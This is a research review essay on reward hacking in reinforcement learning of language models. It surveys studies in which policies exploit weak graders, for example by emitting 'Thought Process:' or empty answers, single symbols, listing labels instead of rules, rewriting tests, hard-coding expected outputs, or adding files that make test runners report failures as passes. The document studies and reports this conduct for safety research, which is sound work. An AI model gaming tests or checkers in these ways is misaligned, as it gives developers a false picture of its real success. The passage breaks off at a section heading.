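MBPP is a collection of short Python programming tasks with about three tests each, so few that wrong programs often pass them. A later project, MBPP+, wrote about a hundred extra tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies on the same 250 tasks, rewarding half of the runs for passing the original tests and the other half for passing the extra tests. The two halves were otherwise the same. Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO, with five runs per grader for each of three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The preprint has a single author, but Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis in writing before the data existed.

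With the first model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests, but this came with almost no difference in ability. On 292 tasks outside the training set, all scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the stronger grader scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weaker one. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both sets of policies improved on the starting model, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

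False positives, programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as a trend. In the arithmetic runs with the planted "python" flaw, by contrast, nearly every output eventually contained the trigger.

A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. For the other two models, it was 0.81 and 0.70. On tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. With only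 16 samples per task, the audit missed some leaks, and 74 tasks that had looked clean produced false positives during training.

The extra tests are flawed too. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the first model and classified 47.57% as truly wrong programs. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, and programs that failed only on inputs the task description didn't cover. This estimate is less certain than the preregistered results because it fell from 68.84% as the classification rules became stricter. If it is about right, about 7% of rewarded programs were wrong.

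### Selecting errors and learning to make them

Zhang argues that the weak tests selected errors the policy was already making, and that training did not teach the policy to exploit the tests. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first training steps. The untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs. On 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang checked, these outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. The programs did not converge on a formula. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

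A policy has to write a trigger before training can reinforce it, so most exploited flaws also begin as errors that the policy already makes. Beginning as an existing error therefore doesn't show that a flaw was ignored. The flat share is stronger evidence, because the share would grow if the policy were exploiting the flaw.

The reward reinforced some wrong programs. If four of eight programs for a task pass and two of the four are wrong, all four have the same advantage, so the update reinforces the wrong ones as much as the right ones. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage.

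But an error that earns reward on one task is of little use on the next. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass the three tests for one task, while a program that fails on an empty list may pass the tests for another. These errors meet the first two requirements for learning a flaw, since the policy makes them and they earn reward, but they share no single trigger that the policy can repeat. They resemble the imagined grader's arbitrary set of texts in this respect, and differ from the hard-coded outputs in the SimHack runs, which worked on every problem. A general habit of ignoring unusual inputs would carry over between tasks. However, a careless program earns no more reward than a correct one, so the habit helps only on tasks the policy can't solve properly.

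The result fits the shortcut prediction, but it is also what one would expect if only the error rate mattered. The tests separated right programs from wrong ones well enough for J, the factor that scales the training signal under random errors, to be positive. Zhang notes that the analysis by Rad and colleagues then predicts no growth in wrong outputs. The analysis in fact predicts that wrong outputs die out, but they declined in only one of the three models. Evidence that more than the error rate matters therefore has to come from other graders.

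The flat share is also limited evidence because the policies had little practice on each task. The first model's 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of all the programs it wrote in its five runs on the original tests, which implies about 6,400 programs per run. With groups of eight and 250 tasks, each run visited each task about three times. Egashira and colleagues, by comparison, sampled 128,000 outputs in a run. Zhang extended the test to 800 steps for two of the models, with three new runs per grader, and again found no growth. Zhang could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek-Coder, but would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B. Even 800 steps means only about six visits per task. A policy that met the same weak tests hundreds of times might memorise how to pass each one with a wrong program, as supervised networks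 eventually memorise random labels.

Wrong answer keys are another source of errors with no shared trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, with no collapse like the "python" one.

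### Judges that accept an opening phrase or an empty answer

Language-model judges can have flaws that let one short text pass on almost any question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, reports a training run against a judge that tended to approve answers consisting only of a stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, the run ended with 94.26% of outputs reading "Thought Process:" instead of answering the question.

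Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained policies against a judge that answered only yes or no. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, five of ten runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and this behavior was established within about 170 steps. Empty answers made up 88% of the judge's false positives.

An empty answer is about the easiest output to reproduce. A judge that approves a blank is close to the exception noted for the arbitrary set, where one passing text earns reward on every question. The phrase "Thought Process:" is similar, and it also has the advantage that language models often start their reasoning with words like these. Neither result includes a measure of how often the starting policy produced the trigger, so that explanation remains a guess.

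The ten runs split evenly, which could happen if a rare trigger spreads only after a few lucky samples. Identical set-ups could then end differently, and measurements of the grader and the starting policy could at most give the probability that a run will collapse.

Li and colleagues then trained the judge to reject the strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets occurred again. However, a new search found other strings that the judge approved in 8.75% to 31% of cases. The training runs therefore did not collapse even though the judge still had flaws that a determined tester could find, which is some evidence against the view that a policy finds every flaw that exists.

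### Two verifiers with similar weaknesses and different outcomes

A verifier is a grader that compares an answer with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of verifier on mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. A rule-based checker scored each answer first, and a language model then reviewed the rejected ones, because the checker often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected notation.

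Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters on this reviewing task. Its accuracy improved on a fixed collection of answers. It recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its approvals were right, up from 68%. But it failed as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the score from a separate GPT-4o check, which stood in for the true reward, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text. They also saw reward hacking with this verifier on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions.

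Training against the same verifier before it was fine-tuned did not lead to hacking. Huang and colleagues tested both versions with 13 kinds of nonsense answer to 471 problems. Lone symbols fooled the fine-tuned version in 29.5% of cases and the original in 23.6%. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned version in 10.6% of cases and the original in 20.8%. Based on these rates, one would have expected training against either version to have similar outcomes.

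Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original version. This can't be the whole explanation, since training started from the same base model in both cases. The two versions may also differ in how reliably individual strings work, which the published rates don't show. For each problem, the test drew one string at random from each category, so a rate of 29.5% could mean that every string works occasionally, or that one string works nearly always and the others fail. A policy could exploit one reliable string far more easily. If this is right, an audit should report the success rate of the best single string across many prompts as well as the category average.

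Huang and colleagues found that nonsense answers fooled generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, more than discriminative verifiers, which give the verdict directly. One discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted about 1% or fewer of the nonsense answers in each category they highlight. In a full training run, its scores stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o check. Huang and colleagues think that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a network to ignore irrelevant features. The comparison involves few verifiers, which also differ in size and training data, so it is better evidence about these particular verifiers than about the two designs.

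The fine-tuned verifier would have looked safe if Huang and colleagues had stopped at 400 iterations, because the hacking began later. That delay matters for the weak programming tests too.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Every trigger so far is a fixed piece of text. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw that a model can exploit by the same method each time, but with a different text for each problem. The tasks give descriptions of trains, labelled by whether they go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the trains in the problem and compares the results with the labels. It therefore also accepts a list of the eastbound trains (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on), which can't be used to predict whether any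 other train goes east.

Helff and colleagues rename the objects to tell a list from a rule. If train 0 becomes train 7 and its red car stays red, a rule still gives the right labels, but a list that mentions train 0 no longer does. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the same check after the renaming.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker as its reward and the other with the renamed check. With the ordinary checker as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving them about 3.5 points apart at the end, on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the scores never separated. Because only the grader differed, this is direct evidence that the flaw caused the behaviour,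 though it comes from one pair of runs.

The lists were probably rare at the start. The released OLMo-3 7B, a close relative of the model that Helff and colleagues trained, produced no successful shortcut in 1,000 tasks. In the arithmetic experiments, phrases that appeared in about 5% of outputs and tended to go with wrong answers died away, so a simple rule based on initial frequency would have predicted that the policy wouldn't learn this flaw either. Two things may have made up for the lists' rarity. The labels are in the prompt, so a model that reasons about the task can work out that repeating them satisfies the checker. Copying them also works on every problem, however hard the real rule is to find.

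Models also exploited the flaw more often where honest success was scarce. Helff and colleagues tested 16 released models and settings and counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, so the result does not establish a general effect of difficulty. It does agree with the policy-gradient calculation, in which a trigger gains less as the policy's other answers improve.

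Longer training seems to have mattered too. OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts, while its successor OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning under the same general set-up, produced 13 in 1,000 tasks. This somewhat supports the view that policies find certain flaws late in training. Models trained without reinforcement learning with automatic checkers produced none, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how developers trained the closed models.

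Some answers phrased the list as a rule, stating that a train goes east if it contains this particular car, or that one, and so on through the problem. Helff and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a pressure towards concealment. But the prompt asks for a rule, and a policy that has learned to write in the requested form would produce the same answers without any pressure to hide the list.

### Wording, length and other surface features

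A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, not just its final answer. Gupta and Joshi report two studies in which policies exploited such models. Tiwari and colleagues, in *Reward under Attack*, used GRPO to train a policy against a process reward model, then found that rephrasing the policy's solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward. Gains from better reasoning should mostly survive rephrasing, so a large part of the gain evidently depended on wording. The rest may be real improvement, or exploitation of something deeper than wording. Agrawal, Liu and Huang, in *VeriGate*, used a process reward model to score whole answers, and the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

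One of the process reward models held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but a policy still exploited it. Resistance to such attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn, because training samples fluent text from a particular model, while the attacks can produce strings that no policy would write.

Length is the oldest well-documented case. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues linked it to much of the apparent gain from preference training. A policy finds this flaw easily because its responses to any prompt already vary in length, slightly longer ones score slightly higher, and the same adjustment works for the next prompt. Egashira and colleagues found that narrow length intervals were hard to exploit, but when the reward is for greater length, the policy only has to write more, not hit a particular length.

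*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured five strong reward models and found that they still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier efforts to remove these. It also found new biases, towards the style of particular language models and towards the order in which answers appear. Because these are measurements of graders, they show which flaws a policy could have learned, but not which ones a policy did learn.

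In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that such measurements can mislead if taken only before training. They changed the formatting, tone or stock phrases of responses while keeping the content the same, and recorded how far a reward model's preference moved. Then they gave less weight to the training examples where it moved most. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when they repeated the measurement during training, but fell to 66.4% when they measured only once, before training. The network's shortcuts became visible only after it had begun to learn the task. The programming audit did succeed in advance, but it measured how a fixed grader scored a policy's outputs, and a fixed grader's preferences don't change during training.

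### The flaws side by side

The table sets out the cases. "Not reported" means that no published figure for the trigger's frequency before training was found.

| Flaw | Trigger | Same trigger on all prompts? | Initial frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few program tests (Zhang) | A different bug for each task | No | About 15% of passing programs | No growth in 400 or 800 steps |
| Judge approves stock openers (Zhao and colleagues) | "Thought Process:" | Nearly | Not reported | 94% of outputs |
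| Judge approves blanks (Li and colleagues) | Empty answer | Nearly | Not reported | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs |
| Fine-tuned verifier approves nonsense (Huang and colleagues) | Single symbol or gibberish | Probably | Not reported | Exploited from about step 450 |
| Same verifier before fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues) | Single symbol or gibberish | Uncertain | Not reported | Not exploited |
| Checker tests only the labels (Helff and colleagues) | List of labels | Same method, different text | Probably rare | Exploited from about step 250 |
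| Process reward model favours wording (Tiwari and colleagues) | Phrasing of the steps | Probably | Not reported | 43% of reward gain lost on rephrasing |
| Reward model favours length (Singhal and colleagues) | Longer response | Yes | Varies within every group | Much of the apparent gain |

In every case of exploitation, the policy could reuse one text or one method on new prompts. In the clearest case without exploitation, the programming tests, it couldn't. This agrees with the shortcut prediction. Error rates do not explain the difference, because the programming tests produced false positives steadily from the first step, while the lists of labels, which were exploited, seem to have started with almost none.

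However, this isn't a controlled comparison. The programming study used smaller policies than the verifier and label studies, a different kind of task, and far fewer samples than the arithmetic runs. Model size alone doesn't explain the result, because Egashira and colleagues saw a model with 1.7 billion parameters collapse within 500 steps when the trigger was a single word. The smaller number of samples might explain it. The prediction also depends on initial frequency as much as on any other column, but that column is nearly empty.

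### Whether simple flaws are only easier to notice

The main objection to this record is that it may overrepresent simple flaws because researchers notice them more easily. An output that consists of one brace is obviously wrong. But if a policy learned to write arguments with a gap that only an expert would see, its reward would rise, its answers would look better, and researchers might not investigate. Suppose policies learned ten simple flaws and ten subtle ones, and researchers noticed nine of the simple flaws and two of the subtle ones. Then 82% of the flaws in the published record would be simple, although only half of the learned flaws were.

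There is direct evidence that subtle exploitation is harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues in which a language model tried to detect cheating in synthetic records of programming work. When the model could compare ten records at a time, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. For cheating that depended on the meaning of the code, the scores stayed between 0 and 0.4. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to distinguish wrong programs that had passed the tests from correct ones. Its AUROC was 0.89 for programs by the small trained policy and 0.62 for its own programs. The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how well the model judges its own work, but it suggests that a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect.

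The same suspicion applies to the usual lists of exploited features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis as patterns that policies exploit. A short script could count every item on this list, which the paper takes from earlier work and does not measure.

Some detection methods are less exposed to this bias. Researchers can score the same outputs with a second, more accurate grader, and a gap between the two scores reveals exploitation whatever triggers it. The extra programming tests, the GPT-4o check and the renamed trains all use this method, so the flat share of false positives in the programming study doesn't depend on anyone recognising a pattern. The method fails when the second grader makes the same errors as the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Yixin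 Liu and colleagues in which training against reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the more trusted judge used as a check. These outputs won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing test.

A few results do point to exploitation without a simple trigger. In a study of medical questions by Mahmoud and colleagues, also in the survey, a weak judge scored answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not really meet grew from 39% to 65%. The survey describes no single phrase that accounts for this. The policy may have learned to write answers that seem to cover each point, which is close to the imagined expert gap.

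We can't conclude from the record that most learned flaws are simple, because nobody knows how many subtle ones went unnoticed. The record is better evidence that flaws with a reusable trigger spread once a policy finds them, because an independent score can detect a subtle flaw as well as a simple one. For the same reason, the objection doesn't undermine the contrast with the programming tests.

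Listing a grader's flaws before training would reduce the bias further, since one could then track all of them, including those that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes part of this. It applies fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, to the graders themselves, and looks for defects such as a checker that accepts printed output as proof that a function works. It offers this as a diagnostic to run before training, so it lists flaws but doesn't show which ones a policy goes on to learn. Audits have found other flaws that nobody seems to have followed up. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy would benefit only on those problems, and only when its answer was almost right. The shortcut prediction is that a policy would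 not learn to exploit this flaw, and a training run on problems with large answers could test that.

### What the survey of 58 studies concludes

Gupta and Joshi reach a conclusion close to the shortcut prediction. In their synthesis, the harm from a grader's error depends more on whether the policy can discover and repeat its trigger than on how often the error occurs. When the policy can do so, training levels off too low or collapses. Random errors mostly delay learning, while systematic errors that the policy can't trigger slowly reduce accuracy or do only limited damage. They add that whether the policy finds an exploitable error depends on its existing habits, and that the severity of the result depends on the training budget and on how much reward the policy can earn without exploiting the error.

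This is not independent confirmation of the cases above, because the survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, used their paper as one of four starting points for its search, and relies on most of the studies in the table. It also overstates one result. It reports that the weak programming tests left accuracy on other tasks unaffected, but Zhang claims only that any loss was probably below 0.75 points for the first model.

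The evidence is narrow, as Gupta and Joshi stress. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on one run or one pairing of policy and judge. They found no training studies of graders for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

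The reliance on one model family matters because the prediction depends on what a policy already writes. In one study, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test questions before. Whatever the cause, a model that can improve this much on random rewards may also respond to a flawed grader differently from other models.

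## Experiments that change what the policy does before training

If a policy's existing habits help determine which grader flaws it learns, changing those habits while keeping the grader fixed should change the outcome. The comparisons so far don't test this cleanly. The instruction-trained model that never wrote "python" differed from the base models in many other ways, and the untrained models in the programming study happened to make errors that the tests missed. A cleaner experiment starts with two copies of one model and gives only one of them a new habit or new knowledge before reinforcement learning.

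### A few cheating examples among thousands

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57, using each number once. It receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes, with a basic reward for following the required format. The model can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test to accept any answer, or changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the true reward.

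Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off, while the other six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned those six on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They kept the 15,599 solutions whose tests passed, as a developer with no access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

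| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on the solutions first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Hacked | Not among the six |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hacked | Not among the six |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not hack | Hacked in 96% of outputs at the end |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not hack | Hacked in 80–90% of outputs at its peak |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | Did not hack | Hacked in under 20% of outputs |
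| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not hack | No sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not hack | Hacked in almost no outputs |

Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models hacked. The fine-tuning was tested on the six that had not, and it raised the number of hackers among them from none to two. In both of these models, the true reward collapsed.

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so something other than the cheating examples might have caused the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by removing those examples and repeating the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78 out of 1. So the cheating examples, about one in 80, determined whether this model learned to exploit the grader. The researchers didn't report repeat runs, and identical set-ups can end differently, but a gap between almost 0% and 96% hacking is hard to attribute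 to luck.

It is surprising that so few examples were enough, because in the arithmetic runs with planted phrases, "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of outputs, was associated with wrong answers and died out. The difference may come from when the policy cheats. Given the puzzle above, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried several combinations, wrongly concluded that none worked (83 − (96 ÷ 6 + 10) = 57 does) and rewrote the test. A policy that cheats after failing will mostly do so on puzzles where its other answers fail too. If one of eight answers hacks and the other seven fail, the hack has an advantage of √7, about 2.6. Averaging a trigger's frequency over all prompts would then understate how common it is on the prompts where hacking has the largest advantage. Khalifa and colleagues don't break down the frequency of hacking by difficulty, so this explanation is untested.

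### More cheating examples, or fewer honest ones

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models hacked earlier when the set contained more cheats. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of outputs at all three percentages. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at around 50% with 10% or 20%.

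They attribute these differences to the share of cheating alone, because the set size was the same. However, each extra cheat replaced an honest solution, so the models trained on the most cheating also had the least practice at solving puzzles. Two comparisons suggest that practice matters. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in under 20% of outputs after training on about 190 cheats and 15,400 honest solutions, but in about 80% after training on 100 cheats and 1,900 honest solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of outputs without fine-tuning, three times as often as after fine-tuning on the set with 5% cheats. Fine-tuning on a set that included cheating apparently reduced this model's hacking, presumably because it learned to solve the puzzles from the honest solutions that made up most of the set. The two percentages come from different measurements, a final test and a training curve, so the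 comparison is rough. It is consistent with the policy-gradient calculation, in which a trigger gains less when the policy's other answers earn reward.

### Why Llama-3.1-8B's resistance matters

Llama-3.1-8B received the same examples, grader and reinforcement learning as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but almost never hacked. The exploit, rewriting the test, takes the same short edit for both models, so its simplicity can't explain why only one of them learned it. The number of examples they saw can't explain it either.

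Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training may account for the difference, but they don't test this. It would help to know how often each model hacked after fine-tuning and before any reward. The paper reports only that the rate was nearly zero for all of them, which could mean 1 output in 100 or 1 in 10,000. With eight answers to each of 32 puzzles per training step, the first rate would produce two or three hacks per step and the second would produce one every 39 steps. So Llama-3.1-8B may not have learned to hack because the fine-tuning examples barely changed its behaviour, or it may have hacked often enough at first and still not learned to do it. Only the second explanation would be evidence against using the initial rate of hacking to predict whether a model learns it.

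The result also matters because much of the evidence on grader flaws comes from Qwen models. In Countdown-Code, every Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters hacked in at least one of the two conditions, while the only model of that size from another family did not hack in either. A small amount of cheating in the fine-tuning data may therefore not have the same effect on every model.

### Examples can change the kind of exploit

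The cheating examples may also influence which flaw a policy exploits. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reward alone, always changed the puzzle and never the test. Given a target of 57, it tried several sums, settled on one that came to 175 and changed the target to 175. This exploit is close to what the model already did, since it had to edit the puzzle file to enter any answer. But the two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the cause.

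The policies also learned more than a single trick. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, hacks made up 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, and 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. Many of the hacks hard-coded the expected outputs instead of rewriting the test. Measuring only how often a policy produces one particular trigger would miss this general habit.

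### Telling a model about flaws

Some flaws are too obscure for a policy to find by accident. For example, a program submitted for testing can include an extra file that makes the test software report failures as passes. A policy trying to solve the problem has little reason to write such a file unless it knows what the file does.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models this kind of knowledge before reinforcement learning on programming tasks, either by describing possible hacks in the prompt or by training the models on synthetic documents that discussed them. The models then learned to use the hacks during reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) followed the same approach with four openly available models and added controls that help separate the effect of the knowledge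 from that of the reward.

In the version with documents, Hu and colleagues first trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic texts that mentioned three ways to fool a widely used testing program. They then trained it on ordinary conversations, after removing any that mentioned the hacks, and finally ran 500 steps of GRPO on difficult programming problems. The GRPO prompt did not mention hacking. All four models learned to hack, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned later and hacked less often than the others. Scores from a stricter grader that blocked the three exploits showed that the exploits accounted for most of the gap between training reward and real success.

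Hu and colleagues also tested the documents and reinforcement learning separately on two of the models. Models given only the documents or only reinforcement learning rarely passed even the flawed grader. Every policy could have exploited these flaws, but for these two models, neither knowing about them nor training on the reward was enough alone. The documents presumably made the exploits common enough for reward to reinforce them. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the exploits appeared at the start of reinforcement learning, which would have tested this directly.

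The documents described the hacks as misaligned behaviour that developers did not want. The models learned to hack anyway, so the documents evidently did not need to present the hacks as acceptable to make them available to the models.

One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, so its resistance to grader flaws in Countdown-Code wasn't general. Hu and colleagues started from the base version of the model, used documents instead of worked examples, and chose problems hard enough that honest solutions seldom passed. Any of these differences could explain why Llama-3.1-8B hacked in their experiment but not in Countdown-Code.

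Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, provide weaker evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They first trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find faults. They then trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions would fail. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, while runs without them started later or never started. The documents therefore made hacking start sooner and more reliably, but they didn't change the rate it reached in the runs that hacked, which was about 100% either way. This experiment can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the documents both informed the model and encouraged it to hack, and the prompts in every run already contained hints about the hacks.

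### Improvement from random rewards

Random rewards are another way to see how much the starting policy matters, because they favour no behaviour over any other. If every answer passes with the same probability γ, the false-positive rate is γ, the false-negative rate is 1 − γ, and J = 1 − γ − (1 − γ) = 0. By that analysis, the policy should learn nothing. Yet in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) mentioned earlier, random rewards raised MATH-500 scores by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did, while other model families gained little. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems, and they set out three competing explanations.

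Shao and colleagues' own explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO and related algorithms that limits how far one batch of outputs can change the policy. A typical rule stops increasing a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, and stops decreasing it once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so only the limit on falling applies to it. Random rewards push such a token up and down equally often, but clipping cancels some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones. For a rare token, both limits can apply. On this account, common habits tend to become more common even when rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, and doing so more often would raise its accuracy if that style works well for it.

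The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random and other uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Training would still amplify something already present, but the score would rise because the model recalled more of the test.

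Others argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and that the model's strength matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over outputs. Concentrating a strong model on its likeliest answers may improve its accuracy, since those answers are often right, but doing so with a weak model may entrench its errors. If so, amplifying frequent behaviour isn't peculiar to Qwen, and whether it helps depends on what that behaviour is.

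More recent results support the claim that other model families can gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem, but with random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, with a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The result was very different without the instructions, so the prompt evidently had to bring out the useful behaviour before random updates could reinforce it. The paper also reports that two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, so how often a behaviour appears in the training samples doesn't fully determine how a policy responds.

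The dispute is still open, and the studies differ in their prompts, clipping rules and models. None shows which grader flaws a policy will learn, since a random reward has no trigger to exploit. But they do suggest that when a habit spreads during training, the grader may be rewarding it by mistake, or it may have spread because it was common to begin with. Gupta and Joshi recommend a comparison run with random rewards, which would help tell these apart.

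### Frequent behaviour and simple behaviour

Countdown-Code and the experiments with documents provide good evidence that what a policy does or knows before training causally affects which flaws it learns. They provide much less evidence about simplicity bias, because they changed how likely a policy was to use an exploit but not the exploit itself. For example, an edit that makes a test accept everything is just as short after a model has seen examples of it as before.

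As with the planted phrases, the simplest behaviours are not always the most frequent. Models easily reproduce a standard software licence despite its length, because it appears in so much code. A single line that ends a program before the tests run is about as simple as an exploit can be, but a model trying to solve a problem seldom writes it.

The study by Hu and colleagues comes closest to comparing exploits by simplicity, since its models were all given text about the same three exploits. If the shortest exploit always won, every model would have settled on ending the program early. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly did, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more often used the extra file that altered the test report, which takes more code. Perhaps its earlier training included many such files, so it wrote them more readily. Without the starting frequencies, it is impossible to tell whether frequency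 outweighed simplicity or whether the longer exploit was the easier one for that model.

Countdown-Code contains two exploits that would suit a proper experiment. Rewriting the test takes the same few words every time, while changing the target requires the model to calculate the value of its own expression. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of the first exploit and another on examples of the second, adjust the number of examples until both copies hacked and solved puzzles at the same rates, and then start reinforcement learning. If the first exploit spread faster, simplicity would have an effect of its own. The fine-tuning would also give the second copy practice at the harder exploit, so researchers would need to measure how reliably each copy could carry out its exploit when asked, as well as how often it did so unprompted.

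## Policy capacity compared with grader capacity

Fine-tuning can give one copy of a model a new habit, but developers more often change a policy by replacing it with a larger one. Most policies in the experiments so far had fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of the few exceptions is OLMo3-32B, which was used to repeat the arithmetic runs. Whether the results hold for stronger policies depends on what a policy gains as it grows and whether its grader improves too.

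### Three capacities that grow together

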